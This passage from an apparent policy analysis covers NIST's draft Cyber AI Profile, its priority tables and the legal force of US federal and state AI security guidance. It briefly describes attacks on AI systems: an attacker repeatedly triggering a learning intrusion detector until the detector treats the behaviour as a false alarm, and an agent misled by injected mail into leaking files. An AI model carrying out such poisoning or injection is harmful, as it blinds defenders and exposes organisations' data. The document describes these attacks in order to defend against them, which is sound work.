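Defensive AI can itself become a target. Under GV.SC-01, Megas and colleagues describe a detection model that keeps learning from daily activity on a network. An attacker finds out what triggers its alarm and triggers it repeatedly without doing any harm. The model gradually learns to treat this behaviour as a false alarm and stops reporting it. The attacker can then use the same behaviour in a real attack. Megas and colleagues suggest turning off continuous learning or validating the data before the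 model learns from it. Turning it off is simpler, but the model will be slower to adapt to genuine changes in the network.

The Cyber AI Profile also warns that accuracy is often a poor measure of a model (ID.IM-01). Suppose a network produces a million events a day, ten of which belong to an attack, and an intrusion detector catches nine of the ten but also flags 1,000 harmless events. The detector is about 99.9% accurate, but fewer than 1% of the events it flags belong to the attack.

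precision = correct alerts ÷ all alerts = 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9 per cent

recall = correct alerts ÷ all attack events = 9 ÷ 10 = 90 per cent

The detector classifies 99.9 per cent of events correctly, but analysts have to read about 112 alerts to find one real attack. A detector that never raised an alert would be 99.999 per cent accurate and miss every attack. Megas and colleagues therefore advise choosing measures that fit the organisation's goals. They also suggest tracking how often people overrule the system (GV.OV-03), which could show that the detector is getting worse before anyone has counted the missed attacks.

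In August 2026, NIST applied a use of this kind to its own framework, releasing a preliminary draft of a quick-start guide to using generative AI for CSF analysis and reporting. *NIST Releases Draft AI Guide for CSF Analysis* (Vance, 2026) describes structured prompts that turn ordinary language into CSF documents. The guide's three worked cases cover reviewing policies, recording an organisation's current security and planning its target. It also includes simulated files from a fictitious company. NIST took comments until 15 October.

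The guide is a practical example of using AI to find where current defences meet a standard, an opportunity listed under GV.PO-01. The grants agency could give a model its password policy and ask which CSF outcomes the policy covers. Staff would still have to check the answer, because the policy may require a yearly review that nobody carries out, and a model given only the policy cannot detect this. The analysis would also list the agency's weaknesses, so the agency should choose carefully which AI service receives its files.

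#### Thwart: resisting attacks made with AI

Thwart concerns attackers who use AI, so it applies even to an organisation that has no AI of its own. Megas and colleagues say these attacks differ from others in their speed and scale, how easily attackers can launch them, and how well they adapt.

The Cyber AI Profile gives three examples of how attackers can use AI. They can write personalised phishing messages, sometimes with faked audio or video. They can generate new malware that gets past software looking for known code. They can also use AI agents to carry out whole phases of an attack, from mapping a network to stealing passwords and collecting data.

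### How to read the tables

The draft has one table for each of the six CSF functions, with a row for each subcategory. Each row begins with the outcome as CSF 2.0 words it, followed by general considerations that apply to more than one focus area and a list of related SP 800-53 controls. The last three columns are for Secure, Defend and Thwart. Each contains a proposed priority, sample considerations and examples of further reading, and the Defend column may also list opportunities for using AI. Where Megas and colleagues found nothing specific to AI, they write "standard cybersecurity practices apply".

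They define the priorities as follows.

| Priority | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Most critical to the challenges of the focus area; organisations should typically address these outcomes most immediately, given available resources |
| 2 | Moderate | The next priority, after the high-priority outcomes |
| 3 | Foundational | Generally important to the focus area, but perhaps less urgent than higher priorities |

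The priority numbers indicate importance, not difficulty. Megas and colleagues want organisations to consider all 106 outcomes, and "Foundational" does not mean low priority. They describe the ranking as "a subjective exercise", based on expert opinion and observations in the field, and expect organisations to adjust it.

The list of controls comes unchanged from an existing NIST crosswalk between CSF 2.0 and SP 800-53, so it would be the same for a payroll system. A manager can use it to find the controls that usually support an outcome, but not to determine which ones matter most for AI.

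Two rows, one from Protect and one from Detect, show how the same outcome can get three different priorities.

| Part of the row | PR.PS-03 | DE.AE-03 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The organisation maintains, replaces and removes hardware in line with risk | The organisation correlates information from multiple sources |
| General considerations | AI requires new hardware (accelerated computing), which needs regular testing, maintenance and updates | None |
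| SP 800-53 controls | CM-7(9), SA-10(3), SC-3(1), SC-39(1), SC-49, SC-51 | AU-6, CA-7, PM-16, IR-4, IR-5, IR-8, SI-4 |
| Secure | **3.** Standard practices apply | **3.** Standard practices apply |
| Defend | **2.** Frequently update the firmware and drivers of hardware accelerators | **1.** AI can spot unusual patterns faster than people, and teams of agents can monitor networks; combining several logs improves detection |
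| Thwart | **1.** AI-enabled attacks could target insecure, untested or unmaintained hardware, so scan and replace more of it | **2.** Standard practices apply |

#### PR.PS-03: maintaining hardware

Suppose a company hosts a chatbot, uses another model to detect intruders, and still runs its heating from a controller it bought 15 years ago. Under Secure, it can look after the chatbot's servers much like any others. Under Defend, it should more frequently update the processors that run the detection model, because a flaw in them could disable its defences. Under Thwart, the old heating controller becomes an urgent problem. Attackers may have ignored it because finding a flaw took a specialist several weeks, but AI could let them find one with little effort.

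The priorities differ largely because the columns cover different hardware. Secure and Defend mostly concern the processors that run AI, while Thwart concerns any device an attacker might reach. A manager who looked only at the priority numbers could easily replace the wrong equipment first.

#### DE.AE-03: correlating information

The leak from Maria's mailbox shows why correlating logs matters. The mail server's log shows a message coming in and an attachment going out, and the file store's log shows her agent opening the bank details. Each event is normal by itself, so only someone who puts them together can see the leak.

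This outcome has top priority under Defend because AI is good at finding such connections. But the leak is an attack on an AI system, so it falls under Secure, where the outcome has priority 3 and no AI-specific advice. Monitoring the inputs, outputs and actions of AI systems (DE.CM-09) does have top priority under Secure, so the agency would at least have the agent's log. It would have to look in the Defend column to learn how much it could gain by combining that log with others.

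### What the priorities show

The table counts the subcategories with priority 1 in each function and focus area.

| Function | Subcategories | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 31 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Identify | 21 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Protect | 22 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Detect | 11 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Respond | 13 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Recover | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **106** | **23** | **28** | **24** |

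Defend has the most top priorities, with 28, and eight of them are in Govern. This makes sense because an organisation that lets software block accounts or isolate computers has to decide who approves those actions and who answers for mistakes. Thwart has 24, and 15 of them are in Identify and Protect, which cover finding weaknesses and preventing attacks. Secure has the fewest, and NIST rates 50 of the 106 outcomes as foundational for it. That supports NIST's general view that securing AI systems is mostly ordinary security work.

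Six outcomes have top priority in all three areas:

- identifying vulnerabilities (ID.RA-01)
- identifying threats (ID.RA-03)
- estimating the likelihood and impact of attacks (ID.RA-04)
- training staff (PR.AT-01)
- keeping logs (PR.PS-04)
- finding the root cause of incidents (RS.AN-03)

A manager with a small budget could reasonably start with these six. They all help people understand what might go wrong or has already gone wrong, and they remain useful however the organisation's use of AI changes.

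The ranking is much less selective for an organisation that wants to cover all three areas, because 48 of the 106 outcomes have top priority in at least one. The Cyber AI Profile does not suggest which area should come first. Each number applies only within its own column, so a 1 under Thwart is not comparable with a 1 under Secure.

The near absence of top priorities in Recover is hard to justify, at least under Secure. Megas and colleagues acknowledge under RC.RP-01 that recovering from the worst attacks on an AI system may require completely retraining the model, which could take weeks. Yet they rate RC.RP-01 as a moderate priority, along with backups of models and training data (PR.DS-11). In SP 800-218A, by contrast, planning for rollback is a high-priority task.

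Some ratings also lack an explanation. Megas and colleagues say they include a rationale where standard practices apply but the priority is high or moderate. Many entries have one, but under Thwart, for example, updating security policy (GV.PO-02) has priority 2 and no rationale. A manager therefore cannot tell whether the rating would apply to their own organisation.

### The breadth of the draft

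#### No definition of AI

Megas and colleagues leave AI undefined so that the profile stays useful as the field changes. Their examples include language models and agents, but also search engines, expert systems, decision trees and A* search, a method from the 1960s that navigation software uses to find short routes.

There is a good argument for defining AI broadly, because any precise definition would soon be out of date and a supplier could design or describe a product to fall just outside it. But some of the profile's advice is wrong for some of the systems the term covers. A note under GV.OC-05 reads "AI output is unpredictable", which is not true of an expert system that applies fixed rules and always gives the same answer to the same input. Advice on retraining and poisoned data does not apply to A* search, which has no training data.

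The lack of a definition also makes it harder to keep an inventory. Under ID.AM-02, Megas and colleagues warn that organisations may find it hard to tell which of their products contain AI. If one department counts the spam filter and another does not, their lists will be incompatible. The organisation can avoid this by adopting one definition for all departments. A footnote in the draft quotes a suitable one from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which describes an AI system as a machine-based system that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives.

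#### An existing security programme

Megas and colleagues assume that the reader's organisation already has a cybersecurity programme to which it will add the AI advice. This saves them from explaining basic security in every row, but the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" doesn't help an organisation that doesn't already have such practices.

The priorities could even mislead such an organisation. Under Secure, authenticating users (PR.AA-03) and maintaining software (PR.PS-02) both have priority 3, because AI changes little about how to do them. An appendix to the draft says organisations may choose to address only the high-priority outcomes first. A small firm starting from scratch that did this would sort its network traffic into four groups before patching its servers. It should start with CSF 2.0 and use the AI profile later.

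#### Three subjects in one table

Megas and colleagues cover all three focus areas side by side, in tables that run to more than 70 pages. In NIST's announcement, Barbara Cuthill, who co-wrote the draft, said that "ultimately every organization will have to deal with all three". The layout makes it easy to see where one measure serves several purposes. Good logs, for example, help an organisation investigate its own agents, train its detection tools and recognise outside attackers.

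The disadvantage is that each column has a different reader. The team that runs a chatbot needs Secure, the analysts who monitor the network need Defend, and an organisation without AI may need only Thwart. Each has to find its own advice in long rows, many of which contain only a statement that standard practices apply. The areas also overlap. Several considerations under Defend, such as giving each agent its own credentials (PR.AA-03), are about securing the defensive AI and would apply equally to agents that do other work. NIST asked reviewers whether it should separate the three areas and whether a spreadsheet would be easier to use. A spreadsheet with filters would solve much of the problem, because each reader could hide the other columns.

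### Thwart and more capable attackers

The advice under Thwart dates from December 2025, when Megas and colleagues wrote that AI agents were increasingly able to operate network scanners, password crackers and other common security tools by themselves. How well their priorities continue to apply depends on how capable such agents become.

Suppose an AI agent could break into a well-maintained company network without human help, using previously unknown flaws, and that each attempt cost $500. Its attacks would fit Megas and colleagues' general description of AI-enabled attacks as fast and easy to launch. They give top priority to maintaining software (PR.PS-02), maintaining hardware (PR.PS-03) and protecting networks from unauthorised access (PR.IR-01). These measures would be less effective against such an agent because an organisation can't patch a flaw it doesn't know about. They are still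 worth taking because they stop weaker attackers and make strong ones work harder, but the organisation should also plan for an attacker who gets in.

That makes detection, containment and recovery more important. Network monitoring (DE.CM-01) has top priority under Thwart, which seems right. Containing incidents (RS.MI-01) has only priority 2, and backups (PR.DS-11) have priority 3. An organisation that expects attackers of this kind should probably raise both to 1. If an attack takes hours instead of weeks, there may be no time to discuss whether to disconnect a server, so someone needs the authority to do it immediately.

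Training staff to recognise phishing is a major theme under Thwart. Three of its 24 top priorities (ID.RA-03, PR.AT-01 and PR.AT-02) are largely about training. Attackers have less need to deceive anyone if they can use a model to find new flaws, but tricking an employee may still be the easiest way to gain initial access to a network, so the training would remain useful.

The advice also lacks detail in places. For eight of the 24 top priorities, Megas and colleagues write that standard practices apply, sometimes with a pointer to the Defend column. Under ID.RA-01, they note that organisations will have to find and fix vulnerabilities faster than earlier policies required, but they don't suggest how much faster. An organisation could set its own limits, such as two days for a serious flaw in any internet-facing system, and check how often it meets them.

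### The comments and the next draft

The Cybersecurity Coalition and the Hacking Policy Council, two initiatives of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, supported creating the profile in their comments to NIST. The centre calls the document the "initial public draft", but NIST uses that name for the next version.

NIST also discussed the draft at a workshop on 14 January 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the main themes as governance, the stability of the profile over time, the parts of AI systems open to attack, the need for consistent AI terms, more specific guidance based on risk, and opportunities to use AI in cyber defence. Participants also discussed use cases and other resources that would make the profile easier to use.

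Some of these themes match weaknesses in the draft. Consistent terms would help an organisation decide whether its spam filter counts as AI. Use cases could show a small firm which rows to read first. Stability is harder to achieve because the priorities under Thwart depend on attackers' capabilities, which can change quickly. NIST could keep the outcomes and general advice fixed and update the priorities separately, perhaps twice a year.

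In the spring, NIST held three online working sessions on the next draft. NIST (2026) set out their subjects in advance.

| Date | Subject | Possible effect on the profile |
|---|---|---|
| 28 April | Responding to comments on the content, including the approach and wording of priorities and considerations | Clearer ratings and reasons |
| 5 May | Strengthening technical areas, including AI agents and zero trust | More advice on permissions and on verifying each request |
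| 12 May | Different delivery formats for different readers | Separate or searchable versions |

Under zero trust, a system checks every request, even one from inside the organisation's own network. This suits agents well because an attacker who misleads an agent is already working from the inside. Zero trust would limit how many other systems a misled agent could reach, though it would not stop prompt injection. The preliminary draft mentions zero trust only briefly, and its advice on agents is scattered over many rows, so both would benefit from more space.

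The next version should also include more references to other guidance. The tables cite SP 800-218A only once, under secure software development (PR.PS-06), although its tasks on training data and weights are relevant to several other rows. The tables leave out the AI Risk Management Framework because NIST is revising it.

NIST planned to release the initial public draft in 2026 but had not done so by mid-November, when the project page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". Because an initial public draft normally goes through a comment period, a final profile is unlikely before 2027. Organisations can use the preliminary draft in the meantime, but any that adopt its priority ratings should record the reasons for their choices as well as the numbers, since NIST may change the ratings.

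## Who has to follow the guidance, and who uses it

Federal agencies must use the SP 800-53 baselines, but no rule requires them to follow the Cyber AI Profile's priority ratings. NIST wrote both documents but cannot enforce either. Any legal force they have comes from statutes, contracts, or the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets policy on agencies' spending and computer systems.

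### What agencies must do

Under FISMA, the head of each agency must provide security "commensurate with the risk and magnitude of the harm" that a breach could cause. According to the U.S. Code's *Federal agency responsibilities*, this duty covers information that others hold for the agency and systems that contractors run for it. Each agency must also test its controls at least once a year and undergo a yearly independent evaluation, usually by its inspector general.

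FISMA requires agencies to follow the FIPS, including FIPS 199 and FIPS 200. The Secretary of Commerce prescribes these standards under the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities for Federal information systems standards*, based on NIST's work. FISMA's list of duties does not name SP 800-53, but OMB's *Managing Information as a Strategic Resource* (2016), better known as Circular A-130, requires agencies to start from one of the three SP 800-53 baselines, tailor it and justify every change.

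Under the circular, agencies' obligations also depend on which series a NIST publication belongs to. FIPS are mandatory. Agencies must also apply the 800-series guidelines, but they have latitude in how they do so, and two agencies can comply with different solutions. They have to apply interagency reports only where OMB directs it, a rule NIST already described on its website in 2008.

The COSAiS overlays and the Cyber AI Profile are interagency reports. The overlays will therefore be optional, even though they adapt a catalogue that agencies must use. OMB could make them mandatory by issuing a memo.

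| Document | Federal agency | Private firm |
|---|---|---|
| FIPS 199 and FIPS 200 | Mandatory | Apply to systems it runs for an agency |
| SP 800-53 and its baselines | Mandatory, with tailoring | Apply to systems it runs for an agency |
| SP 800-218A | Must apply its concepts where relevant, with wide latitude | Voluntary unless a contract requires it |
| COSAiS overlays (IR 8605) | Optional unless OMB directs otherwise | Voluntary unless a contract requires them |
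| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Optional unless OMB directs otherwise | Voluntary unless a contract requires it |

An overlay is optional, but OMB requires agencies to record every control they select in the system's security plan and to implement it. If the grants agency added SA-15(1), on quality metrics, its inspector general could later check whether the metrics worked. An agency that added nothing would have less to answer for, which gives cautious officials a reason not to use the overlay. They still have to address the risks of AI, because their duty under FISMA depends on the harm a system could do, not on which guidance exists.

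A change to the baselines would have much more effect than an overlay. The circular gives agencies a year to make existing systems comply with a revised guideline, and new systems must comply from the day they go into use. If NIST added a control on untrusted instructions to the moderate baseline, every agency with a moderate-impact system would have to implement it or justify leaving it out. But most of those systems have no AI agent, so many agencies would have to justify leaving out a control they never needed.

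The Department of Homeland Security can impose requirements more quickly, because FISMA also requires agencies to follow its operational directives. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the department 30 days to issue directives to speed up the defence of civilian agencies' systems. A directive could require a particular safeguard for AI, but the order mentions no NIST publication.

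Whether FISMA applies to a private firm depends mostly on whose information the firm handles. If the firm that built the grants assistant also hosts it, with the towns' applications on its servers, the agency must make sure that the firm's controls comply with NIST's standards and guidelines. If the firm only delivers software that the agency runs itself, the agency's controls cover the installed product, and FISMA doesn't cover the firm's offices and training servers. A developer with no federal customers has no duty under FISMA, however powerful its models are.

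### SP 800-218A without its executive order

In January 2025, President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, which had called for SP 800-218A. NIST had completed the profile six months earlier, and it stayed in place because its stated authority is FISMA, not the order.

The secure development profile defines its audience using the definition of a dual-use foundation model in Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. Developers therefore have to look up a revoked order to find out whether the profile is meant for their models. A contract that cites the profile should include its own definition of the term.

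The profile is an 800-series guideline, so it falls under OMB's rule that agencies must apply NIST's concepts and principles. This places only a weak obligation on an agency that trains or fine-tunes a generative model. Booth and colleagues tell organisations to consider cost and feasibility when they choose tasks, so an agency could probably comply by going through the table of tasks and recording why it left most of them out. For agencies that buy their AI, the profile is mainly a source of questions to ask suppliers.

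### The end of mandatory software attestation

For a few years, the general SSDF partly bound companies that sold software to the government. President Biden's Executive Order 14028 of 2021 aimed to strengthen the software supply chain, and OMB followed with two memos, M-22-18 and M-23-16. Agencies had to get producers of certain software to sign a statement that they followed secure development practices. CISA published a common form for these statements in March 2024. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) describes the policy as a push for a more standardised approach across the government.

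NIST finished the AI profile, SP 800-218A, four months after CISA published the attestation form, and OMB never extended the attestation requirement to cover it. A company selling an AI product could therefore secure its code and build systems and truthfully sign the form without checking its training data for poisoning.

The Trump administration first dropped a plan to add the collection of these forms to the government's main purchasing regulation. Many in industry took this as a sign that the administration disliked the form, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). On 23 January 2026, OMB director Vought rescinded both earlier memos in a two-page memo, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026). He called the old requirements "unproven and burdensome" and objected that they ignored insecure hardware.

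Each agency now sets its own requirements for suppliers. It may still use the form, and it may ask for a software bill of materials, a list of a product's components. Vought's memo also includes SP 800-218 "and associated appendices" among the documents agencies can consult. The memo does not name SP 800-218A, which is a separate publication, though a generous reading of "associated appendices" might include it.

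The loss is limited because a self-attestation is only the supplier's word, but the form gave every agency the same questions and had a named person sign the answers. The grants agency now has to write its own questions, which it can do fairly easily by citing tasks such as PS.1.3 (protecting weights) and RV.2.2 (planning for rollback) in the contract. But a large supplier can refuse one small agency much more easily than it could refuse terms that every agency had to ask for.

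### Defence contracts

Congress has gone further for the Department of Defense. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the yearly defence policy law enacted on 18 December 2025, orders the department to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires. As far as feasible, the framework must "draw on existing cybersecurity reference documents, including the NIST Special Publication 800 series". That wording covers SP 800-53 and SP 800-218A without naming either. The department may also use the overlays and the Cyber AI Profile, but the section does not refer to them.

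The department must then change its purchasing rules so that contractors who develop, deploy, store or host this AI follow the framework. The section covers model weights, source code, development data and the software that tests a model. The strictest requirements, which apply to the most capable systems, must protect them to a level similar to that of national security systems. That level is far above the moderate baseline assumed in NIST's overlay outline.

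Section 1513 applies only to AI that the department acquires, and it requires the department to weigh the security benefits against how much the framework would slow AI down. It sets no deadline for the framework itself, only for a progress report to Congress, which was due within 180 days, in mid-June 2026. It is unclear whether the department has finished the framework.

A companion provision, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the department 180 days to adopt its own AI security policy. The policy must address prompt injection, model extraction, tampering and several other attacks. Section 1512 calls for "industry-recognized frameworks" but names no NIST document.

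#### The suspended certification programme

Congress wants the department to build the new framework onto existing programmes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). CMMC checks how well defence contractors protect sensitive but unclassified government information. A commercial model's weights would not normally count as such information, so section 1513 would considerably widen what the programme covers.

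However, the department suspended the second phase of CMMC on 13 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) explains that contracting officers must remove requirements for outside assessors from contracts and may ask only for CMMC self-assessments. Contractors must still meet the underlying security terms. During the pause, the department relies on those self-assessments and on government-led evaluations, both based on SP 800-171, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026).

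The department received more than 1,100 responses about reforming the programme, and over half supported the pause. Critics mostly objected to the cost for small firms. But Arrington (2026), a former chief information officer of the department, argues in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* that this is the wrong time to loosen the standard. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that in October the department's task force set out short- and medium-term steps to fix the programme's problems.

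Kirsten Davies, who now holds Arrington's old post, wants CMMC to depend less on assessments at a single point in time. This would suit AI, since contractors may retrain their models between assessments. But frequent self-assessment is a poor substitute for an outside check when the contractor's own staff decide what counts as a significant change. If AI requirements are added to the programme as it stands, contractors will largely assess their own compliance.

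### Cloud authorisation

FedRAMP, the authorisation programme for cloud services, builds its requirements on the SP 800-53 baselines. Cloud companies seek authorisation so that they can sell to agencies. If FedRAMP added an AI overlay to its requirements, which it could do without a new law, any company seeking authorisation for an AI service would have to meet it. FedRAMP can't do this yet, because NIST has not published even a draft overlay.

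A FedRAMP authorisation also covers only the service that handles federal information. A developer could run an authorised service for agencies on one set of servers and keep the weights of its next model on another, where FedRAMP's requirements would not apply. Section 1513 could cover more of the development process, but only for systems the Department of Defense acquires.

### State laws on frontier AI

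The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies to large frontier developers whether or not they sell to the government. Each developer must write, implement and publish a framework that describes how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The framework must also cover cybersecurity practices to protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company (Mayer Brown, 2025).

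Neither requirement mentions NIST. SP 800-218A is an obvious candidate for a national standard on protecting model weights, but a developer can cite an international or industry standard instead. The developer can also describe how it approaches national standards without fully adopting any of them.

The law still gives voluntary guidance some force, because a developer has to implement the framework it publishes. If it commits in that framework to following task PS.1.3 but keeps model weights on researchers' laptops, it has a legal problem as well as a security problem. Careful lawyers may therefore keep the published text vague, since a promise to protect weights with "industry-standard measures" is much harder to break than a promise that two people will approve every transfer.

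According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, the law's definition of a critical safety incident also includes unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their exfiltration, but only when it results in harm. This condition is a weakness, because someone who learns of a theft before any harm occurs might be the person best placed to prevent it.

### Who uses the documents

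The best evidence of use comes from people who write other guidance. MITRE, the Department of Defense and the SL5 Task Force all built AI security documents on SP 800-53, and RAND includes the SSDF in its second security level. NIST, NSA and CISA draw on both CSF 2.0 and SP 800-61, NIST's guide to incident response, in their October practices for agent incidents. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (September 2026) maps 51 vulnerabilities in generative AI to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST's. A security team that reports against a NIST framework can use the crosswalk to see which of these vulnerabilities its existing work addresses.

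Developers' use of the guidance is much harder to establish. No leading developer has published a task-by-task account of how it follows SP 800-218A. Anthropic's published controls on model weights overlap with the profile, but this does not show that the profile influenced them, because RAND recommends many of the same measures. There is also no public evidence that any agency's AI plan requires the profile or that any audit scheme certifies developers against it.

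Organizations may be using the profile without leaving public evidence. A bank, for example, may well put the profile's tasks into a contract with an AI supplier, and such contracts are private. If OMB had extended attestation to AI, there would be a record for each supplier. The frameworks that developers publish under California law are now a better place to look, since a developer that relies on NIST's guidance has a reason to mention it there.

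The large turnout for NIST's workshops and drafts is weaker evidence, because people may take part to influence a document or to sell a product that fits it, without planning to follow it.

### Voluntary guidance or binding rules

The main argument for voluntary guidance is that AI changes quickly. NIST, NSA and CISA, for example, expect new technical solutions to keep changing how organisations carry out their practices. Revising a regulation requires a formal process that can take years, while NIST can issue guidance in months and correct it later. Companies may also speak more openly about their weaknesses to an agency that can't fine them. And binding rules often cost small firms the most, as the complaints about CMMC show.

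The White House has chosen a voluntary approach for frontier models. Its June order sets up an arrangement in which developers can give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It states that nothing in the section creating this arrangement authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

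The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues the opposite in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). It says federal agencies should be able to set formal standards, drawing on the industry's own best practices, and hold companies to them. Under a pure disclosure law, a developer can comply by honestly describing poor security. ARI contrasts California's law with New York's RAISE Act, which required developers to have reasonable cybersecurity protections in the version legislators passed in 2025.

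Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also supported section 1513. Its *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* predicts that the procurement rules will give vendors a market incentive to design security in from the start. That is likely for companies that depend on defence work, but less likely for a developer that earns most of its money from consumers and businesses and could decline a contract whose security terms would slow its research.

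The argument that voluntary guidance is faster to produce is weaker for NIST's AI work than for guidance in general, because the overlays are late even though they are voluntary and no regulation held them up. Participation is an advantage, but the largest companies can afford to send the most people to workshops, and the people a stolen model might harm are mostly absent.

Binding rules make the most sense for protecting model weights. If someone steals a developer's weights and uses them to attack hospitals, the developer bears only part of the damage, so it will tend to spend less on protection than the public would want. This reasoning is weaker for a company's internal chatbot, because most of the harm from a failure falls on the company and its customers, who can complain or leave.

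Making the current documents mandatory would achieve little, though. SP 800-218A lets a developer scan models according to its own policy, and the overlay outline leaves most thresholds blank, so a company could follow both and still be easy to steal from. A law would do more if it specified which attackers a developer must be able to resist and required an independent team to test this every year. NIST's guidance could then remain voluntary advice on how to pass the test, and NIST could revise it whenever attackers' methods change.
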